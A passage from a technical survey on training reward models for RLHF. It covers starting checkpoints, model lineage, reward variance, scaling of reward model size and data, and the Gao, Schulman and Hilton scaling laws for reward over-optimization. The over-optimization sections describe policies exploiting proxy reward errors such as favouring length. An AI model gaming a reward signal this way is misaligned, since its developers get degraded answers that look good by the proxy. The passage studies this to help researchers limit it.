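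The difference is already there before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the chat models assign to these words, and again in those of the base models. To see how prominent it is among all the differences between two language models, they used a result from the mathematics of RLHF. The policy that maximizes the score minus the KL penalty satisfies

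P_policy(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) · exp( score(x, y) / β )

Solving for the score gives

score(x, y) = β · log( P_policy(y | x) / P_start(y | x) ) + a constant that depends only on x

Under mild conditions one can read this equation backwards for any two language models. If Gemma were the starting policy and Llama the tuned one, the log of the ratio of their probabilities would be the reward that turned the first into the second. In practice the raw ratio is dominated by junk. A token to which one model gives a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion has a huge ratio, yet neither model would ever produce it. So they weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

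½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%. The weighted score is 0.4 × log(0.2/0.6), or about −0.44, while the score of the junk token is practically zero.

"Freedom" ranked highest of more than 85,000 tokens for the question about the greatest thing ever, and "Love" ranked second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

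The ten reward models came from various developers, so Christian and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and one from Gemma 2 2B on the same 77,000 Skywork pairs with the same settings, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The two models' rankings of agency and communion words grew closer over roughly the first 4,000 steps, then settled with a gap remaining. This was about a third of the way through the two-epoch run, and the second epoch did not close the gap.

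In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and roughly 100,000 were enough to mitigate it. That threshold is specific to these two starting checkpoints, because reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on either one after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences also showed a striking gap. They were trained with a method that deliberately preserves the starting checkpoint's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

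All of the controlled runs used LoRA. Full fine-tuning might erase more, but the experiment didn't measure that. The experiment also used one-word answers, whereas reward models are normally used to score paragraphs. Earlier work by some of the same researchers did find similar patterns in answers of several tokens. The finding still matters for anyone who chooses a starting checkpoint by its benchmark score, because the Llama-based and Gemma-based models were all near the top of RewardBench and their scores there didn't show the difference.

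### Same recipe, different seed

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, data and much else, but the starting checkpoint can affect the reward model even when checkpoints differ only in their random seed. This seed sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied only the seed to pretrain five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

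The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. When a reward model picked an answer, others from the same pretraining run also rated that answer more highly than those from other runs did, because they had inherited some of the same mistakes.

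This suggests that developers could use different starting checkpoints in an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models so that their errors partly cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and used them for best-of-N sampling on the Reddit summaries. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the SFT model's ordinary output. This happened 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained checkpoint, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, separate pretraining again did better on this task, but there was no significant difference between the ensembles on a dialogue task.

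Separate pretraining runs are far too expensive for most developers. They could get variety more cheaply by starting the ensemble members from different companies' open models, though the T5 experiment did not test this. Varying the seed does not remove every error the members share. After reinforcement learning against the dialogue ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data, because the members all tended to score lists highly.

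### Which part of fine-tuning helps

Nobody has isolated what makes a fine-tuned checkpoint a better start than a base model. One possible reason is that chat models have already learned to read a template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, while a base model has to learn it during reward model training. If this were the only reason, the advantage should shrink as preference data grow, because the base model would have more time to learn the template. The fall from 11.3 points with HelpSteer2 to 3.3 with 350,000 pairs is consistent with this, but the two figures come from different benchmarks and different losses. With the same 350,000 pairs, Llama Instruct still beat the Llama base model by 7.9 points, which seems like too large a gap for the template alone to explain.

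Another possible explanation is the content of the fine-tuning data. Ahrabian and colleagues favour this explanation for safety and difficult chat questions, the two categories where the Tülu SFT start gained most over the base model. Together they account for about four-fifths of its total gain. Fine-tuning data often include examples of when to refuse a request, so a model trained on them should be better at recognizing a proper refusal. In Malik and colleagues' results, the Tülu SFT start also gained most on safety, 7.1 points, and scored lower than the base model on mathematics. But the Qwen Instruct start scored 3.3 points lower on safety than the Qwen base model, so fine-tuning does not always improve safety scores.

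Earlier preference training is a third possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The final Tülu model and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and went through preference training, yet reward models trained from them score 4.1 points apart on RewardBench 2. The final Tülu model also does no better than the Tülu checkpoint that had no preference training. Something else in Meta's post-training must account for the difference, but the data for that post-training are not public.

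A fairly small experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations. A developer would fine-tune one copy of a base model on conversations with the right template but trivial content, fine-tune a second copy on ordinary helpful answers, and then train a reward model from each on the same preference pairs.

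## Whether the reward model should share the policy's origin

Reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark accuracy than those that started from any of the Tülu models. But benchmark accuracy doesn't take into account the policy that the reward model will later help to train. Starting from the policy's own SFT checkpoint has the advantage that the reward model already represents the kind of text the policy writes, but it also gives the reward model the same gaps in knowledge. If the SFT model has learned the wrong date for a battle, a reward model that starts from the same weights is poorly equipped to penalize that error.

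A reward model and its policy often can't share a checkpoint because they differ in size. A network with 6 billion parameters can't start from the weights of one with 175 billion, so the InstructGPT reward model could have shared a checkpoint with at most one of its three policies. A developer who wants a reward model smaller than the policy, but from the same origin, has to start from a smaller model with a similar training history. The practical question is therefore how much lineage the two models should share, where lineage means the sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning stages that produced a model.

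### Seventeen reward models and one policy

The best direct evidence comes from the PPO experiment in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues started every run from the same policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, and varied the reward model. They took the prompts from the Tülu preference data and set the KL penalty β to 0.05. They used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because supporting a second tokenizer is complicated. For each run they report the best checkpoint they found, scored as an average over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

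| Reward model starts from | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT or final | Tülu pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | Tülu pairs with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
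| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-N sampling. In PPO they raised the policy's average by only about 1.5 points, compared with 6 for the nine sound Tülu-based models in the first row. One reward model that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped preferences matched the best Llama-based one in PPO, with a policy average of 56.4.

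Training settings don't explain the gap. With the same Tülu pairs, learning rate and single epoch, the policy scored 56.4 when the reward model started from Llama, and 59.5 and 60.3 in two runs where it started from Tülu SFT. On the combined data, also with matched settings, policies scored 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based reward models and 60.4 with the Tülu-based one. The nine scores in the first row span 1.2 points, so gaps of three to six points are unlikely to be noise. The gap also remained when Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched reward models with β at 0.0325.

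The reward model could start from a checkpoint closely related to the policy's, rather than the same one, and still be good enough. Two of the nine reward models in the first row started from the final Tülu model, and they gave 59.8 and 59.9.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the checkpoint. This is sensible advice for anyone in their position, but it rests on one policy and one outside starting checkpoint. That checkpoint is not very distant either, since it shares a base model with Tülu 3 8B. The experiment has no reward model built on another developer's pretrained model, and no second policy that is more closely related to the Llama-based reward models. If a Llama Instruct policy had learned more from the Llama-based reward models than from the Tülu-based ones, the case for sharing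 the policy's origin would be much stronger.

The two Skywork-only reward models share the policy's lineage, but they had not trained on the Tülu data, which supplied the prompts for PPO. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, which is 1.0 to 3.7 points below the policies trained with the sound reward models that started from the same checkpoint and used Tülu pairs. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in prompts, though the two datasets also differ in their answers, labels and size. The Skywork-only reward models were also weaker in best-of-N, at 49.2 and 50.0, while most of the Tülu-trained ones scored between 51 and 54, so they may have been worse at judging this policy's answers. That explanation doesn't fit the Llama-based reward models, which did best in best-of-N but improved the policy very little in PPO.

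### Self-preference and accuracy

One possible explanation is that reward models slightly favor answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues found this bias by comparing how different reward models ranked the same answers. The preference data also contributed to the bias. Reward models trained on the Tülu pairs ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork pairs did, which is unsurprising because the Tülu pairs include answers from the SFT model.

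This bias alone probably wouldn't harm PPO. Every answer in a PPO run comes from the policy, and PPO responds to whether an answer scores better or worse than expected. If a Llama-based reward model marks down all of Tülu's answers by the same amount, the expected score falls by that amount too, and PPO's updates stay the same. The bias would matter only if it varied among the policy's own answers. For example, the reward model might give its highest scores to the few answers that sound like Llama, and PPO would then use part of its KL budget to imitate Llama's style. The ranking experiment compared answers from different models, so it doesn't test whether the bias varies among answers from a single policy.

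A second possible explanation is the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers, which can be much lower than its accuracy on a benchmark. But the best-of-N results count against this explanation, at least for the beginning of training. Malik and colleagues generated all the best-of-N answers with Tülu 3 8B SFT, which was also the starting policy, and the Llama-based reward models picked better answers than the Tülu-based ones did.

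The low scores suggest that these policies never improved much. Accuracy could still have fallen later through ordinary over-optimization, as PPO moved the policy away from its starting point. But Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then declined would have kept its peak score.

A more mundane possibility is a formatting mismatch. When two models share a tokenizer, PPO code can pass the policy's tokens straight to the reward model. If the reward model was trained on a different chat template from the policy's, it would score text in an unfamiliar format, and a best-of-N script that applied the right template would not show the problem. Anyone repeating the experiment should rule this out first.

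### The spread of scores

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while policy training also depends on by how much. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this difference through a quantity they call reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy, it is the variance of the score over the answers the policy would write:

Var = E[ ( score(x, y) − average score )² ]

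where the expectation E is over answers y drawn from the policy. It equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. A reward model can therefore separate Llama's answers from Tülu's very clearly and still have low variance for a policy whose own answers all score about the same.

Low variance slows learning because of the form of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's weights. Leaving aside the KL penalty, whose gradient is zero at the start, the gradient for one prompt is

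E[ ( score(x, y) − average score ) · ∇ log P_policy(y | x) ]

Each answer pushes the weights towards making itself more probable if it scores above average and less probable if it scores below. The strength of the push is proportional to the distance from the average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the whole gradient is at most

√Var · √E[ ‖∇ log P_policy(y | x)‖² ]

and the second factor doesn't depend on the reward model at all. Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. A reward model that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16, and one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the answers correctly, but the upper limit on the gradient is 40 times smaller for the second.

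Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient made small by low reward variance can't grow quickly once training is under way, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the variance. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. In the example, the variance differs by a factor of 1,600, so the theorem's minimum time is about 12 times longer with the second reward model.

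Two further theorems apply to a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every possible answer. According to the first, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy, while an almost wholly inaccurate one is fast. According to the second, which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score to A and the same low score to everything else, while another does this for B. A policy that sometimes writes A but practically never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn next to nothing from the second, because its answers almost always get the same low score. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but practically never writes A. Neither reward model is better in general, so a benchmark that ignores the policy cannot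 be used to choose between them.

To test this on real models, Razin and colleagues used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as the true judge and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The share of pairs sampled from the policy was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero, and the remaining pairs used answers from a public dataset. They divided each reward model's scores by their overall standard deviation, since doubling every score would otherwise quadruple the variance. After this step, the variance is roughly the share of the total spread that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and gives the policy nothing to learn from.

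As the share of the policy's own answers fell from 100% to zero, reward variance fell from 0.63 to 0.31. Accuracy on the policy's answers fell from 66.0% to 58.7%, while accuracy on the public dataset rose from 63.0% to 76.2%. A developer who looked only at held-out pairs from the public dataset would have picked the reward model that was least accurate on the policy's answers.

Razin and colleagues also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Across the reward models they compared, the true improvement after one epoch of policy training had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the artificial model combined perfect accuracy with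 the lowest variance. When they repeated the experiment with a policy of 1 billion parameters, the correlation for variance fell to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with improvement in both experiments, at 0.94 and 0.89, so a reward model seems to need both. These correlations are imprecise because each experiment included only a handful of reward models.

In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four published reward models. The reward model that produced the largest true improvement differed between policies. A small Gemma-based reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

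These results make the RewardBench 2 finding less surprising, because they show how an accurate reward model can fail with a particular policy, but they don't show that lineage is the cause. All five of the trained reward models started from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, so the twofold difference in variance came entirely from the preference data. The Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 were trained on the Tülu pairs, which include answers from the policy, and still did badly. Their scores may have been too tightly bunched, but checking this would require the variance of those scores over the Tülu policy's answers, which Malik and colleagues do not report.

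The scale of the scores might also have affected the results. Unless the PPO code rescales the scores, halving all of them has the same effect on the trade-off as doubling β, so two reward models with different scales produce different effective penalties at the same β. The second value of β that Malik and colleagues tried was only 35% lower than the first, which would not correct a large difference in scale.

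### Recipes that cross lineages

At least two recent recipes succeeded with a policy and reward model of different origins, which suggests that a shared origin isn't necessary. The clearer case is from Amazon. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) started its policy from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. For the last stage of training, it used a published Skywork reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two models come from different developers and pretraining runs.

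This stage raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. They did not try a GLM-based reward model, so a reward model related to the policy might have done better still. The policy and the reward model they used are also not entirely separate in origin, because some of the policy's 9 million fine-tuning examples contain text that Qwen models wrote.

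They had more trouble choosing prompts, and tried three public datasets. With HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Yet the reward model separated chosen from rejected answers most widely on this dataset, by 6.7 points on average, compared with 4.2 on the dataset they finally used. As in the Pythia experiment, a reward model's performance on stored answers poorly predicted its usefulness on answers from the policy.

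In the second case, *Nemotron-Cascade*, an Nvidia group (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained policies that started from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, using a reward model that started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This is only a partial counterexample, because the two Qwen generations come from the same developer and may well share pretraining data. The group also tried starting the reward model from Qwen3 models, but dropped them because they scored lower on RewardBench than Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

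Across three policies, scores on ArenaHard rose from 70–77 to 90–93. Scores on a competitive programming benchmark rose by 9 to 11 points, although the prompts contained no programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter and less repetitive answers. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions such as a word limit, fell by 14 to 21 points. The researchers attribute this drop to an overlap between the training prompts and IFEval's, and to a reward model that favours qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. A later stage of training more than made up the loss.

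The Nvidia group also used only prompts from the reward model's training data, after finding that unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. This finding agrees with the Skywork-only rows in RewardBench 2. Across the three projects, the evidence for matching the prompts is more consistent than the evidence for matching the lineage.

Both of these recipes used GRPO, and this may be part of the reason they worked. In the Nvidia version, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and each answer's push on the weights is proportional to

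( score − group average ) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so eight scores between 4.00 and 4.07 have the same effect as eight spaced in the same proportions between 1 and 8. A reward model whose scores are bunched together can therefore still move the policy, which plain policy gradient would not allow. But the division also amplifies noise. Chang and colleagues calculate that one success among 16 answers gets the same push whether it beats the rest by 1.0 or by 0.1, and they dropped the division in another stage of their pipeline, where a language model's noisy grades served as the reward. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO, so the choice of reward model still matters.

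### The value function

Using PPO is a separate, practical reason to keep the reward model close to the policy. PPO's value function does nearly the same task as a reward model, so copying the reward model's weights, as in InstructGPT, gives it a better starting point than training a new output layer from scratch.

A value function copied from the reward model has to take the same tokens as input as the policy, because PPO needs an estimate at each of the policy's token positions. A reward model with another tokenizer splits the text in different places, so its copy can't supply those estimates directly. This favours a reward model from the same model family, but it doesn't require the same checkpoint or size. InstructGPT's largest policy, for example, had a much smaller value function. A developer can also start the value function from the SFT model with a new output layer and use any reward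 model, provided the code converts the policy's answers to text and tokenizes them again for scoring.

GRPO has no value function, and neither does RLOO, the method Razin and colleagues used for most of their experiments. RLOO samples several answers to each prompt (two in their runs) and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. The practical reason for a shared start therefore doesn't apply to developers who use these methods.

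The value function's starting point may also have affected the Llama and Tülu results. If each value function in the RewardBench 2 runs began as a copy of the reward model, then the Llama-based runs had both a mismatched reward model and a mismatched value function, and either could have limited the policy's performance. Repeating the comparison with GRPO, or with every value function started from the Tülu SFT model, would separate the two effects.

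## What a larger reward model gains

A larger reward model is usually more accurate and tends to be less prone to over-optimization. But it needs more compute to score each answer the policy writes during training.

### Accuracy on the same data

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters to judge summaries, using 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the model size raised held-out accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, doubling the model size raises accuracy about as much as tripling the data.

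Malik and colleagues have since trained reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters from newer models, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoints and Llama 3.1 Instruct. They used the same 350,000 pairs for every reward model. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

| Domain | Tülu SFT, 8B | Tülu SFT, 70B | Llama Instruct, 8B | Llama Instruct, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 80.8 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
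| Instruction following | 38.8 | 36.9 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 89.8 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Focus | 88.9 | 77.8 | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 60.6 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| Average | 68.2 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 76.1 |

Using almost nine times as many parameters raised the averages by 4.0 and 3.3 points, but much of that gain came from the ties domain, which is small and volatile. Over the other five domains, the larger size gained 1.5 points with Llama and only 0.3 with Tülu.

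Those small averages combine large gains on some tests with large losses on others. Factuality and mathematics scores improved by 7 to 10 points, which makes sense because larger language models have more of the knowledge needed to spot a false claim or a wrong step. Scores on Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question, fell by 11.1 points with Tülu and 4.2 with Llama. Malik and colleagues don't explain the drop. They did most of their tuning at 8 billion parameters and ran the larger models only with the settings that had worked best at that size, so a well-tuned 70-billion-parameter model may do better than the table shows.

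### The same size with better data

The best reward model in the RewardBench 2 results has only 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) trained it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and it scored 84.1, well above both 70-billion-parameter models in the table. Malik and colleagues used the same starting checkpoint and loss for a model that scored 72.8, so the difference of 11.3 points has to come from the preference data and the training settings. This gap is more than three times what Malik and colleagues gained by moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion Llama.

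Liu and colleagues had 26 million pairs compared with 350,000, but the amount of data alone doesn't explain the result. They started with 40 million public pairs, many with unreliable labels, and sorted them in two stages.

In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs with the help of search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that the annotators had checked. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the results, looked for human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly or with little confidence, and fetched similar pairs for labelling. They fetched eight similar pairs for a wrongly ranked pair and three for a pair ranked correctly with 70% confidence.

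This stage covered fewer than a million pairs. The group filtered the rest with its reward models, one of which was trained only on human-checked labels. If all the filters agreed with a pair's original label, the pair went into the training set without further checks. When people later inspected a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the combined filter had kept.

The group also measured the effect of sorting on an earlier version of the data. As unsorted pairs accumulated over the eight rounds, the average benchmark score of the reward models trained on them rose only from 70.0 to 72.2. With sorted pairs, it rose from 71.0 to 79.0, and it reached 83.0 when the group also put back pairs that had failed the check, with their labels reversed. With the same kind of filtering but no human guidance, the score reached 74.2.

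A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 of the sorted pairs, had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues used more pairs than that. RewardBench 2 wasn't among the six benchmarks, but the result makes it hard to attribute the gain to the number of pairs alone.

Size still mattered when the data was good. Liu and colleagues trained seven reward models of different sizes on the same 26 million pairs. The last two columns of the table come from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the right and wrong answers. In its easy condition the right answer also has the more attractive style, and in its hard condition the wrong answer does.

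| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 64.3 | 91.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 74.7 | 91.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.1 | 97.0 | 86.5 |

The RewardBench 2 score rises by 16.9 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, and still by 12.5 points without the ties domain. On RM-Bench, the larger Qwen3 models are hardly any better when style favors the right answer, but much better when it favors the wrong one (the hard condition). Data also matters here, since the older 70-billion-parameter model that the group had outperformed scored 54.0 in the hard condition, slightly below the smallest model in the table.

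The choice of model family also affects the score. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama-based model scores 5.9 points higher than the Qwen-based one trained on the same data. That is about twice the gain from increasing the Qwen model's size from 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues trained no model in this series larger than 8 billion parameters because of the cost of training and running it, so their results don't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model would gain another three points or more from the same data. They did find that the data advantage carried over to policy training. With two different policies, a 4-billion-parameter model from the new series produced better results than their earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model.

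### Which preferences need a large model

The mixed results by domain suggest that some kinds of judgement benefit from size much more than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, each on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers. The answer with more net votes in each pair was treated as the chosen one. They tracked each model's loss on three groups of tests.

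The adversarial tests contain well-written answers with a planted fault, such as a factual error or a reply to a slightly different question. On these tests, the loss fell steadily with more training data at all three model sizes.

The objective tests have checkable answers, as in programming, mathematics and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two but got worse on harder ones such as GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion model improved on all of them. A developer who tested only the smallest model could have concluded that training on forum votes doesn't help a reward model judge correctness.

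The subjective tests record which answer a person or a language model preferred. On these tests, more training data did not lower the loss at any size, and the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion one. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was part of the reason. Many judges prefer longer answers with more formatting, so a reward model that gives less weight to these features will disagree with them more often. When the group adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective tests. It stayed slightly behind on the third, which GPT-4 had labeled.

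Their training records support this explanation. The reward models' preferences followed length more closely than the forum votes did, but this reliance on length tended to weaken with more data and larger models. Early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% on pairs where the shorter one had. Almost all the later improvement came on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

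The group also trained models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum data. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the larger model was than the smaller one, averaged over the tests of each kind.

| Kind of test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
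| Adversarial (3 tests) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Subjective (3 tests) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Safety (4 tests) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

On objective tests, the larger model's advantage more than doubles between the smallest dataset and the largest. The datasets also differ in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, but it suggests that a large reward model needs plenty of data before its extra knowledge shows. On matters of taste, a tenfold increase in model size added at most two points.

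These results agree with the gains in factuality and mathematics on RewardBench 2 but not with the fall in focus, because larger models did better on Wang and colleagues' tests of off-topic answers. That makes it more likely that the fall came from the data or tuning in the RewardBench 2 experiment than from size.

### Measuring over-optimization

Accuracy on stored answers doesn't show how well a reward model performs once a policy trains against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimization depends on the reward model's size. They used another reward model in place of human judges because human judging would have required an enormous number of labels.

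This gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and its scores counted as the truth. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was the chosen one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 pairs this way, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

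They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the KL penalty to zero in PPO because they had found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

To compare runs, they needed a measure of how far optimization had gone. They used the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they worked with its square root:

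d = √KL

For best-of-N sampling, the divergence depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Picking the best of 16 answers gives a KL of 1.84 and a d of about 1.4. Picking the best of 1,000 gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of about 2.4, so best-of-N moves away from the initial policy very slowly as N grows. PPO reached the same improvement at a much higher KL, so values of d are not comparable between the two methods.

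If R is the gold score, measured from zero at the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how quickly optimization improves the answers, and β describes how strongly further optimization works against that improvement. Each proxy has its own α and β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried.

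### Where the curves peak

The best place to stop is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak and its height are

d* = α / 2β and R* = α² / 4β

At twice that distance, the gold score is back to zero and all the benefit has gone. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R* = β · exp(α/β − 1)

Here the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

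The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a small and a large reward model both have α = 0.6 in best-of-N sampling, but that β is 0.15 for the small one and 0.10 for the large one. The small model's curve peaks at d = 2 with a gold score of 0.6, and the large model's at d = 3 with 0.9. These peaks correspond to an N of about 150 for the small model and about 22,000 for the large one. Using the small model to pick the best of 22,000 answers would give a gold score of 0.45, lower than the 0.6 it reaches with 150.

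Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β because the location of its peak depends exponentially on α/β. If α stays at 0.6 and β falls by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4, so the KL divergence there rises from about 7 to about 55. The best gold score rises from 0.82 to 1.48.

### What changed the coefficients

In the experiment, β fell smoothly under both methods as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly with size, but for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from a smaller β.

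Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as effects of different errors in the proxy. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, optimization selects partly for answers that the proxy happens to overrate. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises only half as much as the proxy's score. Such noise reduces α but can't make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the proxy misjudges answers unlike those in its training data, for instance by continuing to reward length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think such failures account for most of β. The WorldPM results suggest one way size could reduce them, since larger reward models relied less on length.

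Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, although the coefficients varied less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Larger proxies generally improved faster beyond that point, but they needed nearly as many comparisons to reach it. Gao and colleagues mention that other internal OpenAI results contradicted this last finding.

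Fresh labels are another way to limit the damage. If a developer splits a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of

β · d · log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. The experiment tested neither assumption. The extra score is proportional to β, so at a given distance, fresh labels should help most when the reward model is small.

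The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the more capable policy did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A proxy of 3 billion parameters gave similar results. With only two policy sizes, the comparison could have missed a weak trend.

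### How far the results carry over

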